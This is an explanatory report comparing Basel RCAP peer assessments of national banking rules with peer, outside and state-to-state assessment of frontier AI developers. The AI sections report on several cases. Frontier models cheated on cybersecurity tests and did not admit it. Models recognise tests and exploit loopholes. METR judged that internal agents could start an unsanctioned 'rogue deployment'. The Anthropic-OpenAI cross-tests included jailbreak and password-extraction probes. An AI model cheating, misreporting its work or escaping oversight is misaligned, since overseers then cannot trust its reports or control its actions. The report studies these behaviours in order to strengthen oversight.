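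Follow-up is looser. Later teams normally return to the deviations that an earlier team considered material. Between assessments, a country has to report only when it changes its rules, so it has nothing to report if it leaves a deviation in place. If it does change its rules, it can ask for a better grade. The Basel Committee's list of published assessments includes no yearly self-reports on follow-up after March 2019.

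### What the assessors found

Between 2012 and 2016, assessors reviewed the capital rules of every member and found more than 1,000 deviations. Members corrected most of them during the assessments.

The next round covered the Liquidity Coverage Ratio (LCR), which requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The Basel Committee's *Review of all members' implementation of the LCR completed* (2017) found more than 200 deviations. Members had already corrected the vast majority, and most of the rest were not material. A mistranslated definition and a large gap in the rules each count as a deviation, so these counts are better evidence of how thoroughly the assessors read the rules than of how much safer banks became.

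The two most important reports on capital, on the European Union and the United States, came out in December 2014. The EU was materially non-compliant overall. Of its fourteen components, eight were compliant and four largely compliant. The approach that lets banks use their own models for credit risk was materially non-compliant, partly because the EU lowered the capital required for loans to small businesses. The component on counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other side of a derivatives contract fails to pay, was non-compliant. Basel III requires capital against losses from a decline in the other side's creditworthiness, but EU law exempted contracts with many companies, pension funds and governments.

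The United States was graded largely compliant overall. Its two worst components, securitisation (in which banks turn pools of loans into securities) and the standard method for market risk, were materially non-compliant, mostly because Congress had barred regulators from relying on credit ratings, which the Basel text used. The remaining components were compliant or largely compliant. In both assessments the overall grade was one step above the worst component, the highest that the current rule of thumb would allow.

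The EU kept the parts of its law that had received the lowest grades. In 2019 it extended the small-business discount to larger loans, and in 2020 it brought the change forward to help the economy through the pandemic. The law implementing the final part of Basel III, most of which took effect in January 2025, kept both the discount and the derivatives exemption. Banks now have to report the capital they would otherwise have needed for the exempt contracts, so outsiders can better judge what the exemption is worth.

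Other members made partial corrections. Assessors first reviewed Japan's capital rules in 2012. By the follow-up, Japan had dealt with some of the findings, according to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2016). A country has much less reason to go on correcting once it has the grade it wants. Australia did well overall in 2014, although assessors judged that two parts of its definition of capital departed materially from Basel. According to a commentary published by Mondaq, these departures were technical and had not affected the overall result, so Australia might keep them for good.

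The round of assessments that began in 2018 covered a rule on stable long-term funding and a limit on how much a bank can lend to any one borrower. It ended in December 2025 with Britain, which the Basel Committee (2025) found largely compliant on both. Russia is missing from that round and has had no report published since 2016. The Committee also excludes Russia from its adoption figures because Russia's data have not been updated since September 2021.

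### The timetable to 2030

Assessors are now working on two sets of rules, including the leverage ratio. This ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, without risk weights, and serves as a backstop in case the weights are wrong. A team of about four assessors and a leader usually covers several countries at once. The first reports, on Australia, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Britain, appeared in October 2026, and Canada's was due in the same quarter.

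The other set consists of the final Basel III rules on risk-weighted assets, where each country gets its own team and grades on eight components. The Basel Committee expects to publish the reports in this order:

| Expected publication | Leverage ratio | Final rules on risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland | Hong Kong |
| Spring 2027 | China, EU, Indonesia, United States | |
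| Late 2027 | Argentina, Brazil, India, South Africa, Turkey | Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
| Spring 2028 | Hong Kong, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, Singapore | Saudi Arabia |
| Late 2028 | | Australia, Britain, Canada, Indonesia |
| Spring 2029 | | EU, Switzerland, United States |
| Late 2029 | | Argentina, Brazil, China, India |
| Spring 2030 | | Mexico, South Africa, Turkey |

The table gives the dates of the reports. Most members require their banks to apply the rules by April 2027, so a lenient rule may be in force for two or three years before a team examines it.

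The Committee also puts some pressure on late members. It will grade a country non-compliant by default if the country has not published all its final rules on risk-weighted assets by 1 January 2028, and it will show the grade on its website until the country publishes them. That date ends the five-year phase-in that members agreed on when they set January 2023 as the starting date.

This matters most for the United States. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported that the American proposal of March 2026 had no deadline, which makes it hard for risk managers to get funding for the work. If the regulators publish final rules before 2028, the United States will avoid the default grade even if banks don't have to follow them yet. The assessors would still treat a phase-in longer than Basel's as a deviation, but they would measure its effect as of January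 2028 and report on it in 2029.

### Why small deviations go and large ones stay

Many small deviations are probably accidents. A regulator turns hundreds of pages of Basel text into national law, sometimes in another language, and leaves out a condition or misreads a definition. Few people gain from the mistake, and the regulator can often correct it without asking parliament. Its officials also have to discuss the mistake with foreign colleagues they will meet again. Chayes and Chayes described this kind of non-compliance, and pointing it out is often enough to get it corrected.

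The large deviations in the EU and the United States were deliberate. European legislators wanted cheap credit for small businesses, and Congress blamed the rating agencies for their part in the financial crisis. Even a supervisor who fully agreed with the report could not have repealed either law. Only politicians could have, and they do not sit on the Basel Committee and lose little if it disapproves of them.

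The earlier compliance condition, *c* < *p* × *L*, gives the same result. Peer assessment brings *p*, the chance that others notice a breach, close to 1, but it does little to increase *L*, the loss that follows, which is mostly embarrassment. A regulator will therefore correct any deviation if doing so is less of a burden than the embarrassment. Suppose a bad report does a regulator 10 units of harm. The regulator has fifty small deviations, each with a burden of 0.1 units to correct, and one large deviation with a burden of 100. It corrects the fifty for a total of 5 units and keeps the large one. Reviewers can then truthfully report that the country corrected 98% of its deviations, although the remaining one may matter more than all the others together.

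Still, the corrections are better evidence of an effect than most research on soft law provides. A regulator receives a list of deviations and changes its rules within months, just before the cut-off date. That timing is hard to explain without the assessment. Some regulators may have already planned the corrections and put them off until an assessment gave them a deadline, but even then the assessment at least sped them up.

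So peer pressure seems to work well on officials and badly on legislatures. Some governments may also have dropped plans for large deviations because they expected a poor grade. Nobody has measured this, and it would be difficult to do, because a rule that a ministry abandons in draft usually leaves no public trace.

### Why members accept review

A regulator that agrees to an assessment risks public criticism from foreigners. Andrew Walter, who documented mock compliance in East Asia, argues that regulators accept this because they benefit from belonging to a club. Members of the Basel Committee help write the standards, learn early about coming changes, and gain standing with investors and other regulators. Outsiders get none of these benefits, though many end up adopting the standards anyway. Members are expected to submit to review, and they would lose far more by falling out with the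 other members.

The argument fits the countries that joined in 2009, when the Committee expanded beyond the rich economies. In 2013 the Committee graded two of them, China and Brazil, compliant overall on capital. Both had waited a long time for a seat and had a reputation to build. Their banks also already held a lot of capital, so a good grade required less of them than it would have of European banks.

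Club benefits give the other members less leverage over the EU and the United States than over other countries, because the Basel Committee would hardly be worth belonging to without either of them and a threat to exclude them wouldn't be credible. Both accepted review, as the argument predicts, but then kept their most valuable exceptions. Membership seems to explain why a country accepts review better than it explains how the country responds to the findings.

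Reciprocity might also make assessors lenient, since an official from the country they criticise this year may later lead the review of their own. The Committee still published the low grade in its 2014 report on the EU, when nine EU countries had seats on it, which is good evidence that reciprocity does not prevent all serious criticism. Smaller favours, such as classing a doubtful deviation as immaterial, would be harder to detect.

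### A good rule and a bad supervisor

RCAP grades the text of the rules, not how supervisors apply them. If a rule matches the Basel provision, the assessors are not expected to check whether banks follow it. A similar assessment of Thailand after 1997 might well have missed the generous treatment of bad loans, because Basel I included little on when a loan counts as healthy. A country could therefore earn the top grade even if its banks were close to insolvent.

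The Financial Sector Assessment Program, which the IMF and the World Bank have run since 1999, does cover supervision. Their staff examine how a country supervises its banks in practice, using the Basel Committee's core principles for supervision, as part of a wider study of risks to its financial system. They can therefore find a supervisor that is too weak or too close to the banks, which RCAP is not designed to do. Since 2010 the IMF has made the part on financial stability compulsory for the most important financial centres. But the program relies more on judgement than RCAP does, and its reports on any one country are usually years apart.

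Some of the FSB's peer reviews compare all members on one subject, such as bankers' pay. Others examine what a single country has done about earlier recommendations, often those of the IMF and the World Bank. Neither type grades a country against a full standard, so a government can't get a better grade by correcting a few rules, and newspapers have no grade to report. The FATF comes closest to combining the approaches, since its evaluators rate both a country's laws and their results.

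The Basel Committee also runs separate thematic assessments of individual banks to see whether they calculate their ratios consistently, according to its *RCAP* page. In one, published in 2013, it asked 32 large banks to estimate the risk of the same hypothetical loans. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, the differences between estimates could move the ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though most banks were within one. The spread came from the banks' models and from what their supervisors allowed, which a comparison of legal texts would not have revealed. The Committee has not yet repeated this for the final Basel III rules, because members have to finish implementing them first.

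Grading the text also has a practical advantage. Two experts may never agree on whether a supervisor is tough enough, but they can usually agree on whether a law contains the number 72.5. A review limited to things that people can look up is easier to defend to a government that dislikes the result. However, it leaves out supervision, where mock compliance most often happens.

### When national rules are stricter

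Basel standards are minimums, so RCAP assessors treat a stricter national rule as compliant and list it in an annex. The American Bankers Association, a trade group, has complained that RCAP counts departures from Basel even where the national rules are stricter, but this is not how the current method works.

The complaint is stronger against the next step, in which the assessors don't let a stricter rule make up for a weaker one elsewhere. Suppose a country's lenient rule on derivatives reduces the capital its banks need by 2, while an extra requirement for its largest banks adds 5. Its banks need 3 more than the Basel standards require, but the assessors count the 2 and disregard the 5. American banks have reason to find this unfair, because their regulators added requirements that many other countries did not.

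The Basel Committee could reply that members agreed on a minimum for each kind of risk. The extra 5 may fall on one group of banks while the missing 2 leaves the banks that trade most in derivatives with too little capital. If offsetting were possible, nearly every government could find a strict rule to offset its favourite exception, and assessors would have to negotiate how much each should count.

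That seems a good enough reason to keep the method, but it means the grade measures how closely a country followed the agreement. Someone who wants to know which country's banks are safest should look instead at how much capital they hold and who checks the figures.

### What peer assessment needed

RCAP depends on standards precise enough to compare with national rules. Even the Basel standards are unclear in places. When assessors cannot settle what a provision means, they can leave the point out of the assessment and refer it to the Committee, which may publish a clarification or amend the standard. Neither changes grades already published. If a standard relied mostly on words such as "appropriate", assessors would have to refer nearly every point to the Committee and would have little left to grade.

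Assessors also need information that the public does not have. They can tell how much a deviation matters only because the regulator can get figures from its banks and pass them on, and in return they sign a confidentiality agreement. Without those figures, the 2014 team could have shown that Europe's derivatives exemption departed from Basel but could only have guessed at the size of the departure.

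Members assess one another, which provides the staff for the assessments and much of their legitimacy. Every member is expected to lend experts, who know the subject because they write or enforce similar rules at home. A regulator can hardly object that being assessed is insulting when its own officials have just assessed another member. This works among organisations that do the same job and do not compete for the same customers. National regulators do want their own banks to prosper, so the assessors must come from other jurisdictions and a second team reviews their work.

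Because the final report is published, a regulator that wants to avoid public criticism has a reason to correct its mistakes by a particular date, and it has months to do so. Keeping the first draft private also helps, because a government might defend a mistake in public that it would otherwise have corrected quietly.

Follow-up has been the weakest part of peer assessment. It matters most for the deviations a country wants to keep, since regulators correct the others before the report comes out. The EU received its grade on capital in December 2014, and the next report on its risk weights is due in spring 2029.

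## Peer and outside assessment in frontier AI

AI developers have no equivalent of the banking regulators' reviews, but they have tried parts of the process. In 2025 two competitors tested each other's models, and several developers now let outside evaluators examine models and records that the public can't see. Governments could also assess one another's regulation of AI, as the Basel Committee's members do for banking, but so far this has only been proposed.

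### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results together in August. OpenAI (2025) reports that it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would otherwise have blocked the test questions.

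In one test, OpenAI hid a password in a model's instructions and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. The Claude models and OpenAI's o3 never did. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) less well than o3 and o4-mini. On hard factual questions, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.

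Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that, in Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily than o3 did, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

These results are not a ranking of the models. In one group of tests, OpenAI's staff found the attack prompts by working on OpenAI's own models and then tried the same prompts on Claude, which gave Claude an advantage. Some of the automatic grading was also wrong. OpenAI warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions.

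There is little evidence that either company changed anything because of the exercise. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on. GPT-5, which improved on several of these problems, launched in early August, before the results came out. Anthropic may have shared its findings privately earlier, but OpenAI credits much of the progress to its own training methods and would probably have used them anyway.

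Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The two companies came close to a second round in 2026, this time under a legally binding agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Each would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised to keep no data from the tests, according to a summary by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The companies then dropped the deal for unknown reasons.

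Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests two plausible reasons the companies did not reach a deal. A tester could use a rival's outputs to train a cheaper imitation (distillation). A written warning from a rival would also be awkward evidence in court if the company ignored it and someone was harmed. Ehsan concludes that such testing is unlikely to last unless every developer has to take part, because a company that stays out has no such warnings on file. The proposed deal was also weak as a safety measure because it excluded unreleased models, so a tester could have found a danger only after the model's release.

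OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and model it on FINRA, the American body through which the securities industry regulates brokers. They hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

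A voluntary version of FINRA for AI developers would differ greatly from the original because no government would oversee it. American law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, so it can fine or expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A developer could leave the voluntary version after a bad review.

### What outside evaluators have seen

An outside evaluator doesn't sell a competing model, so a developer can show it more than it could show a competitor. The terms still vary a great deal. In 2025, as OpenAI prepared to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which would let anyone retrain the model, its staff tried to make the model dangerous by retraining it themselves. METR (2025) reviewed their method and sent them 17 recommendations. OpenAI set the scope of the review, and METR needed its approval before publishing an account of it.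 METR also tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, before its release in November, and reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, according to METR's progress report (2025).

METR got much better terms a few months later, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could read the models' reasoning as well as their answers, and learned how the companies used the models internally. It assessed whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human knowing or permitting it. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal one.

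Each company first received a private report. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the rest, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary. This process is fairly close to a Basel review, which has a private draft and a published report. One difference is that METR removed some supporting context without marking each gap (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026), so readers can't tell where evidence is missing.

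Government institutes publish test results too. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A result like that gives developers a specific problem to fix, but the institute cannot make them fix it.

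Developers have sometimes changed their practices after testing or review. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies did much of that testing themselves, so this is only partly evidence for the effect of outside assessment. In October 2026 METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI later widened the coverage.

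Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for such responses systematically in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. They then narrowed these down to the ones that most clearly called for a response:

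| | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Bad news about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate response that the company publicly linked to the finding | 25 |

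Companies documented an adequate response to 14% of the significant findings. Casper and his co-authors found that 40 of the 211 findings had some influence on government policy, but only one led to binding action.

The 14% is a lower bound on how often companies reacted, because a company can fix a fault without announcing it or replace the model before anyone publishes the finding. It may also prefer not to credit an outsider, for the legal reasons Ehsan gives. A Basel report avoids this problem by listing what the regulator corrected and including its reply. AI evaluators could do the same with very little effort, by giving each company a deadline to answer every serious finding and printing the answer, or a blank space if there is none, next to the finding.

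*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that when developers release a model, they often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and explain little about the evaluation methods. It adds that some analyses suggest the quality of public reporting has declined.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes wider doubts about the evaluators' independence and the science behind their tests. Sharing the movement's worries doesn't make an evaluator's results wrong. The greater threat to independence is probably that a developer that dislikes a report can refuse the evaluator access next time. A bank regulator on the Basel Committee can't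 easily refuse review, because members have committed to it.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

If governments assessed one another, a developer's consent would matter less, because its own government could order it to cooperate. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system in detail, proposing an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each country to regulate its own companies.

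The organisation would first write minimum standards with national regulators and companies, and each country would then put them into its own law. Trager and colleagues suggest licences for developers, for large data centres and for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, a threshold that regulators would adjust over time. The organisation would check whether each country had adopted the rules and could reliably enforce them. A small country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

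Countries that passed would agree to restrict trade with those that did not. They would refuse imports of AI products, and of goods made with AI, from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling them advanced chips. Trager and colleagues took the FATF as one of their models, but the two systems diverge after the evaluation:

| | FATF | Proposed International AI Organization |
|---|---|---|
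| Who is assessed | Governments | Governments |
| What assessors examine | Laws, and how well they work | Laws, and the capacity to enforce them |
| Who assesses | Experts from other members | The organisation's own staff |
| Published result | A list of countries that fall short | A certificate for countries that pass |
| Who acts on it | Mostly banks, using their own judgement | Trade authorities, under national law |
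| What a country may lose | Some foreign lending and payments | AI exports and access to chips |

The FATF largely depends on banks to react to its grey list, and researchers still disagree about how much they do. Trager and colleagues would make the reaction a legal requirement. In the stronger version of their plan, a country could keep its certificate only if it restricted trade with uncertified countries. Each government is normally tempted to let others bear the cost of a punishment, but these restrictions would apply automatically, and governments that wanted to avoid them would have to organise to change the rules.

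The plan's proponents cite the FATF's own figures, in which the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They acknowledge in a footnote that the effect on money laundering is hard to assess. A similar organisation for AI might produce many new regulators without making any model safer.

Civil aviation is a more encouraging precedent. The US aviation authority can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if it finds that the country supervises them too loosely by international standards. A similar ban would be harder to enforce for AI. Officials can see where a plane comes from when it lands, but an officer at a port can't tell whether an engineer designed a pump with an uncertified AI model. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export rules would have to develop further.

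The trade threat is also weak against the United States, the country that matters most. If it lost its certificate, other members would have to give up Claude, GPT and Gemini, and few governments would deprive their own companies of those models. The threat would be more credible against a country such as Canada or the United Arab Emirates, whose models customers can replace. A large group of markets could still pressure American developers together, because those developers need foreign revenue to pay for computing power. However, Trager and colleagues warn that the stronger version of the agreement could collapse if a few key markets left.

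The proposal also assumed that the leading AI countries would soon have national regulators with licensing powers. This seemed reasonable in August 2023. The United States, which has the most advanced developers, still has no such regulator, so the organisation would have nothing to certify there.

### What would replace the capital ratio

Basel assessors can measure the effect of a lenient rule in percentage points of capital, but AI assessors have no equivalent measure. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes some possible measures as part of a plan to adapt six Basel III mechanisms to AI governance. The plan covers models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell and are less regulated.

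| Basel III mechanism | Mehta's counterpart for AI | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| Capital in proportion to risk | More testing and tighter controls for riskier models | No full counterpart |
| Extra requirements for the most important banks | The strictest rules for leading developers and computing providers | A similar category in EU law |
| Buffers that rise during credit booms | Requirements that tighten when capabilities advance quickly | None |
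| Public disclosure | Reports on computing power, safety tests and incidents | Partial legal duties and voluntary reports |
| Plans for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model | Partial commitments in some safety frameworks |
| Central banks with technical expertise | A government unit that can check developers' claims | AI institutes in Britain, the United States and the EU |

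The counterpart of risk-weighted assets is a score that Mehta calls effective compute-at-risk:

score = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective computing power used in training, *A* is how autonomously the model can act, and *R* is how many systems and people it can reach. *A* and *R* are scaled from 0 to 1 relative to the most extreme model in the industry. A model with a *C* of 100, an *A* of 0.8 and an *R* of 0.5 scores 40 (100 × 0.8 × 0.5). If its developer persuades the regulator that *A* is only 0.4, the score falls to 20 although the model is the same. Banks reduced their risk-weighted assets in much the same way. Mehta borrows the Basel remedy, a standard table of values that serves as a floor.

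A separate measure counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model:

weighted hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Mehta suggests an access weight of 1.0 for testers who can examine the whole model and 0.2 for testers who can only send it questions. If a team with an independence weight of 1.0 works for 1,000 hours, its work counts as 1,000 hours with full access but 200 if it can only send questions. The weights are placeholders, but they would give developers a reason to grant full access, which would be cheaper than paying for five times as many hours. Mehta's remaining measure, from 0 to 1, is how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure from testers.

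A developer with a high-risk or unreliable model would have to test it more, isolate it more strictly or use it more slowly. This safety work corresponds to a bank's capital, but that is the weakest part of the analogy. If a bank has capital of 8 and loses 5, its creditors lose nothing. A thousand hours of testing make a disaster less likely but don't absorb any of the loss if one happens. Nobody knows how many hours of testing a score of 40 should require, either.

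Mehta acknowledges that an auditor can't check a model's capabilities against a balance sheet, that no market continuously reprices a developer's risk, and that no central bank can step in after a failure. Mehta also anticipates the objection that ratios and tiers might make guesses look precise, and replies that the measures should start as a voluntary pilot in which exercises can prove them wrong. It seems right to test the measures before requiring them, because a regulator that made developers meet a minimum score now would mostly teach them how to raise their scores.

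### The banking conditions applied to AI

Peer assessment in banking relied on a precise standard, private data, assessors who knew the work but did not compete for the same customers, and a published report that regulators had time to prepare for. Follow-up was its weak point. The AI designs meet these conditions to different degrees:

| | Companies test each other | Outside bodies assess companies | States assess each other |
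|---|---|---|---|
| Precise standard | No, each company used its own tests | Partly, since frameworks leave key terms vague | Not yet written |
| Private data | Little, since testing used released models | A good deal in the best cases, with the company's consent | Yes, if national regulators can demand it |
| Suitable assessors | Expert but direct competitors | Expert, but dependent on access | Few experts, and some states are rivals |
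| Publication after time to correct | Joint publication in 2025 | Depends on the contract | Possible on the FATF's model |
| Follow-up | The second round fell through | No general duty to respond | Possible through renewal of the certificate |

Outside assessment is the strongest of the three today, mainly because METR obtained access that competitors would never grant each other. Assessment between states could become stronger, because a regulator can compel a company to hand over data, but this would require institutions that don't exist yet. Testing between companies is best suited to exchanging methods. OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's tests covered areas it doesn't prioritise in its own testing, such as whistleblowing, and a company can learn from such tests without either company grading the other.

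### Too few peers

The Basel Committee has members from 28 jurisdictions, so it can easily find six assessors with no stake in the result. Frontier AI has perhaps a handful of leading developers, most of them in the United States or China. A company that reviews its closest competitor may be harsh to win customers, or lenient because the competitor will soon review it. Ehsan warns that two dominant developers could certify each other and keep smaller ones out. The problem is worse between the United States and China, because either could use an inspection to spy on the other.

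Assessors don't have to come from a country with a leading developer. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models, and other countries could train or hire similar specialists. The industry is also small, so a permanent team of six at each of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute grades would require only 54 people. The difficulty is persuading Washington and Beijing to admit assessors from third countries.

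### Secrets

A thorough assessor may learn how a developer trains its models, where its security is weak and how to defeat its safeguards. Leaked training methods would help competitors, and leaked security weaknesses or ways around the safeguards could help criminals or hostile governments. Bank assessors also handle confidential figures, but competitors can't use a bank's loan data to copy the bank, as they might use leaked training methods to copy a model.

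Trager and colleagues propose keeping most secrets within each country. National regulators would inspect the companies, and the international organisation would see only how well those regulators worked. Some information would still have to cross borders, and for this they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets only a few staff see intelligence from member states and punishes leaks. They admit that this won't always be enough. For instance, if someone discovered how to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, regulators would have to lower the computing threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ to keep covering it, and the country with the discovery might not want to explain why.

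The usual approach for outside evaluators is to give different readers different versions of a report. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full report to the company and a public oversight body. Businesses that use the model would get the findings relevant to them, and the public would get a statement of the assessment's scope, result and limits.

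Confidentiality protects secrets, but a company can also use it to hide bad news. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how some contracts contain an exit clause that lets the developer withhold adverse findings, so the public learns only that a review took place. A better rule would let a company remove evidence but never a conclusion, and would require the evaluator to mark every removal. The drawback is that companies might refuse to take part as long as participation is voluntary.

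### No agreed measure of risk

Experts do not yet have an agreed unit for measuring how dangerous a model is. Testing has also become less reliable, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. An assessor who graded a developer's overall safety would therefore rely heavily on judgement, and the developer could always dispute the grade.

Like frontier AI assessment, international banking supervision also began without a good measure of risk. Basel I treated a loan to a failing company the same as a loan to a healthy one, but supervisors still found a common definition useful. The Basel Committee's Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) only compares each jurisdiction's rules with the text of the Basel standards.

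AI assessors could likewise start with facts that people can look up: whether the developer ran the tests it promised before internal use, who else repeated them, how many hours those testers had, and whether anyone overruled a warning. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the related question of how to make outside access produce useful results, and a fixed list of these checks would be a start. The list would at least reveal whether a developer had skipped its own tests, but it would have to grow as the science improves, because a company could meet every item and still release a dangerous model.

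### Reviews that take longer than the models last

A Basel assessment takes about a year, whereas OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, roughly three months later. The number of releases during a review is

releases = length of review / time between releases

| | Length | Releases, at one every three months |
|---|---|---|
| One RCAP assessment | About 12 months | 4 |
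| Publishing all the reports on the final Basel III rules, late 2026 to spring 2030 | About 42 months | 14 |
| The RCAP round that ran from 2018 to December 2025 | At least 84 months | At least 28 |

A review on the Basel timetable would describe a model four releases old, and the last country in a round might wait through fourteen releases. Even the quick exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI was partly out of date when it was published, because GPT-5 had come out about three weeks earlier.

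RCAP's assessors can take their time because banking rules change slowly. AI models are replaced quickly, so it makes more sense to assess the developer than any single model. METR has said it wants to do this through periodic reviews of each company's overall risk. If a review covers who can stop a release, how the company monitors its agents and whether it follows its own tests, it is still useful when the next model is released.

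Procedures change too. Anthropic, for example, has revised its safety framework several times since February 2026. But an assessor who already knows the company can compare two versions in a few days and review only the changes. A permanent team could do the same with each new model and repeat the full review once a year. To handle sudden jumps, Mehta adds a safeguard that tightens controls as soon as a model crosses a danger threshold, without waiting for a scheduled review.

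Even a fast review may come too late if the company can release the model before the review is finished. Bank supervisors rarely face this problem, because a bank with too little capital usually stays in business long enough for them to act. But once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so an assessor of such a model needs either to finish before the release or to have the power to delay it.

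## From voluntary standard to legal duty

An assessor's finding that a model is dangerous can delay its release only if a law gives somebody the power to order a delay. The Basel Committee can't give orders to a bank with too little capital, but the bank's national supervisor can, because national law gives it that power. On this view, soft law binds firms mainly once national law adopts it.

The claim is hard to test, because governments may prefer to write into law what firms already accept. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) compares two American standards that fared very differently. In 2014 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published a voluntary framework for managing cybersecurity risks. Two years later, officials reorganised the yearly security audits of federal agencies around it. In 2017 a presidential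 order told agencies to use the framework, and agencies that used it poorly risked losing part of their technology budgets. Government contractors followed. Several states, including Ohio and Utah, then gave companies with security programmes based on such a framework a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights also began as a voluntary code, in 2012. Three years later the administration drafted a bill to make it enforceable, but nobody in Congress would sponsor it. Liu attributes the difference to the government's existing control over its agencies' budgets and its choice of contractors. It had no similar power over companies that collect personal data. Two cases can't establish a rule, and the cybersecurity framework is still voluntary for most privately owned infrastructure. But it makes sense that a standard becomes binding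 sooner where an official can already withhold money from those who ignore it.

### Four ways to bring a standard into law

Lawmakers can incorporate a voluntary standard in at least four ways:

- Copying: the law contains the standard's own requirements, as national banking rules contain the Basel minimum.
- Publish and follow: a firm has to write its own policy, publish it and keep to it.
- Legal defence: a firm that follows a recognised standard gets some protection if it breaks another rule. It can also ignore the standard and take its chances.
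- Disclosure of use: a firm has to explain how it uses outside standards, but doesn't have to adopt any particular one.

A public authority sets the limit when it copies a standard into law, but a law that requires a firm to publish a policy and follow it leaves most of the policy's content to the firm.

A single law can use a standard in more than one way. Colorado's AI Act originally required companies that use AI systems to manage risks in line with a recognised standard, and gave them a defence if they did. A state working group later dropped the references to outside standards from its proposed revision, according to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*.

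Courts can give a standard legal weight even without a statute. Fryc points out that judges in negligence cases often look to industry standards when deciding what reasonable care required. If most developers test before release whether their models can help with biological weapons, a developer that skips the test may look careless to a court. Following the standard is not a complete defence, however, and courts have made exceptions where a manufacturer met an industry standard but knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people.

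### What the AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have all passed publish-and-follow laws for frontier developers. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The frameworks have to address catastrophic risks, which the laws define as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The EU and Texas take different approaches:

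| | Main duties | Owed to | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report test results at release; report serious incidents within 15 days | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, but incidents within 72 hours; register every two years | The public and the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
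| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit | The public, the emergency management agency and the attorney general | Registration in January 2027, framework and audit in January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
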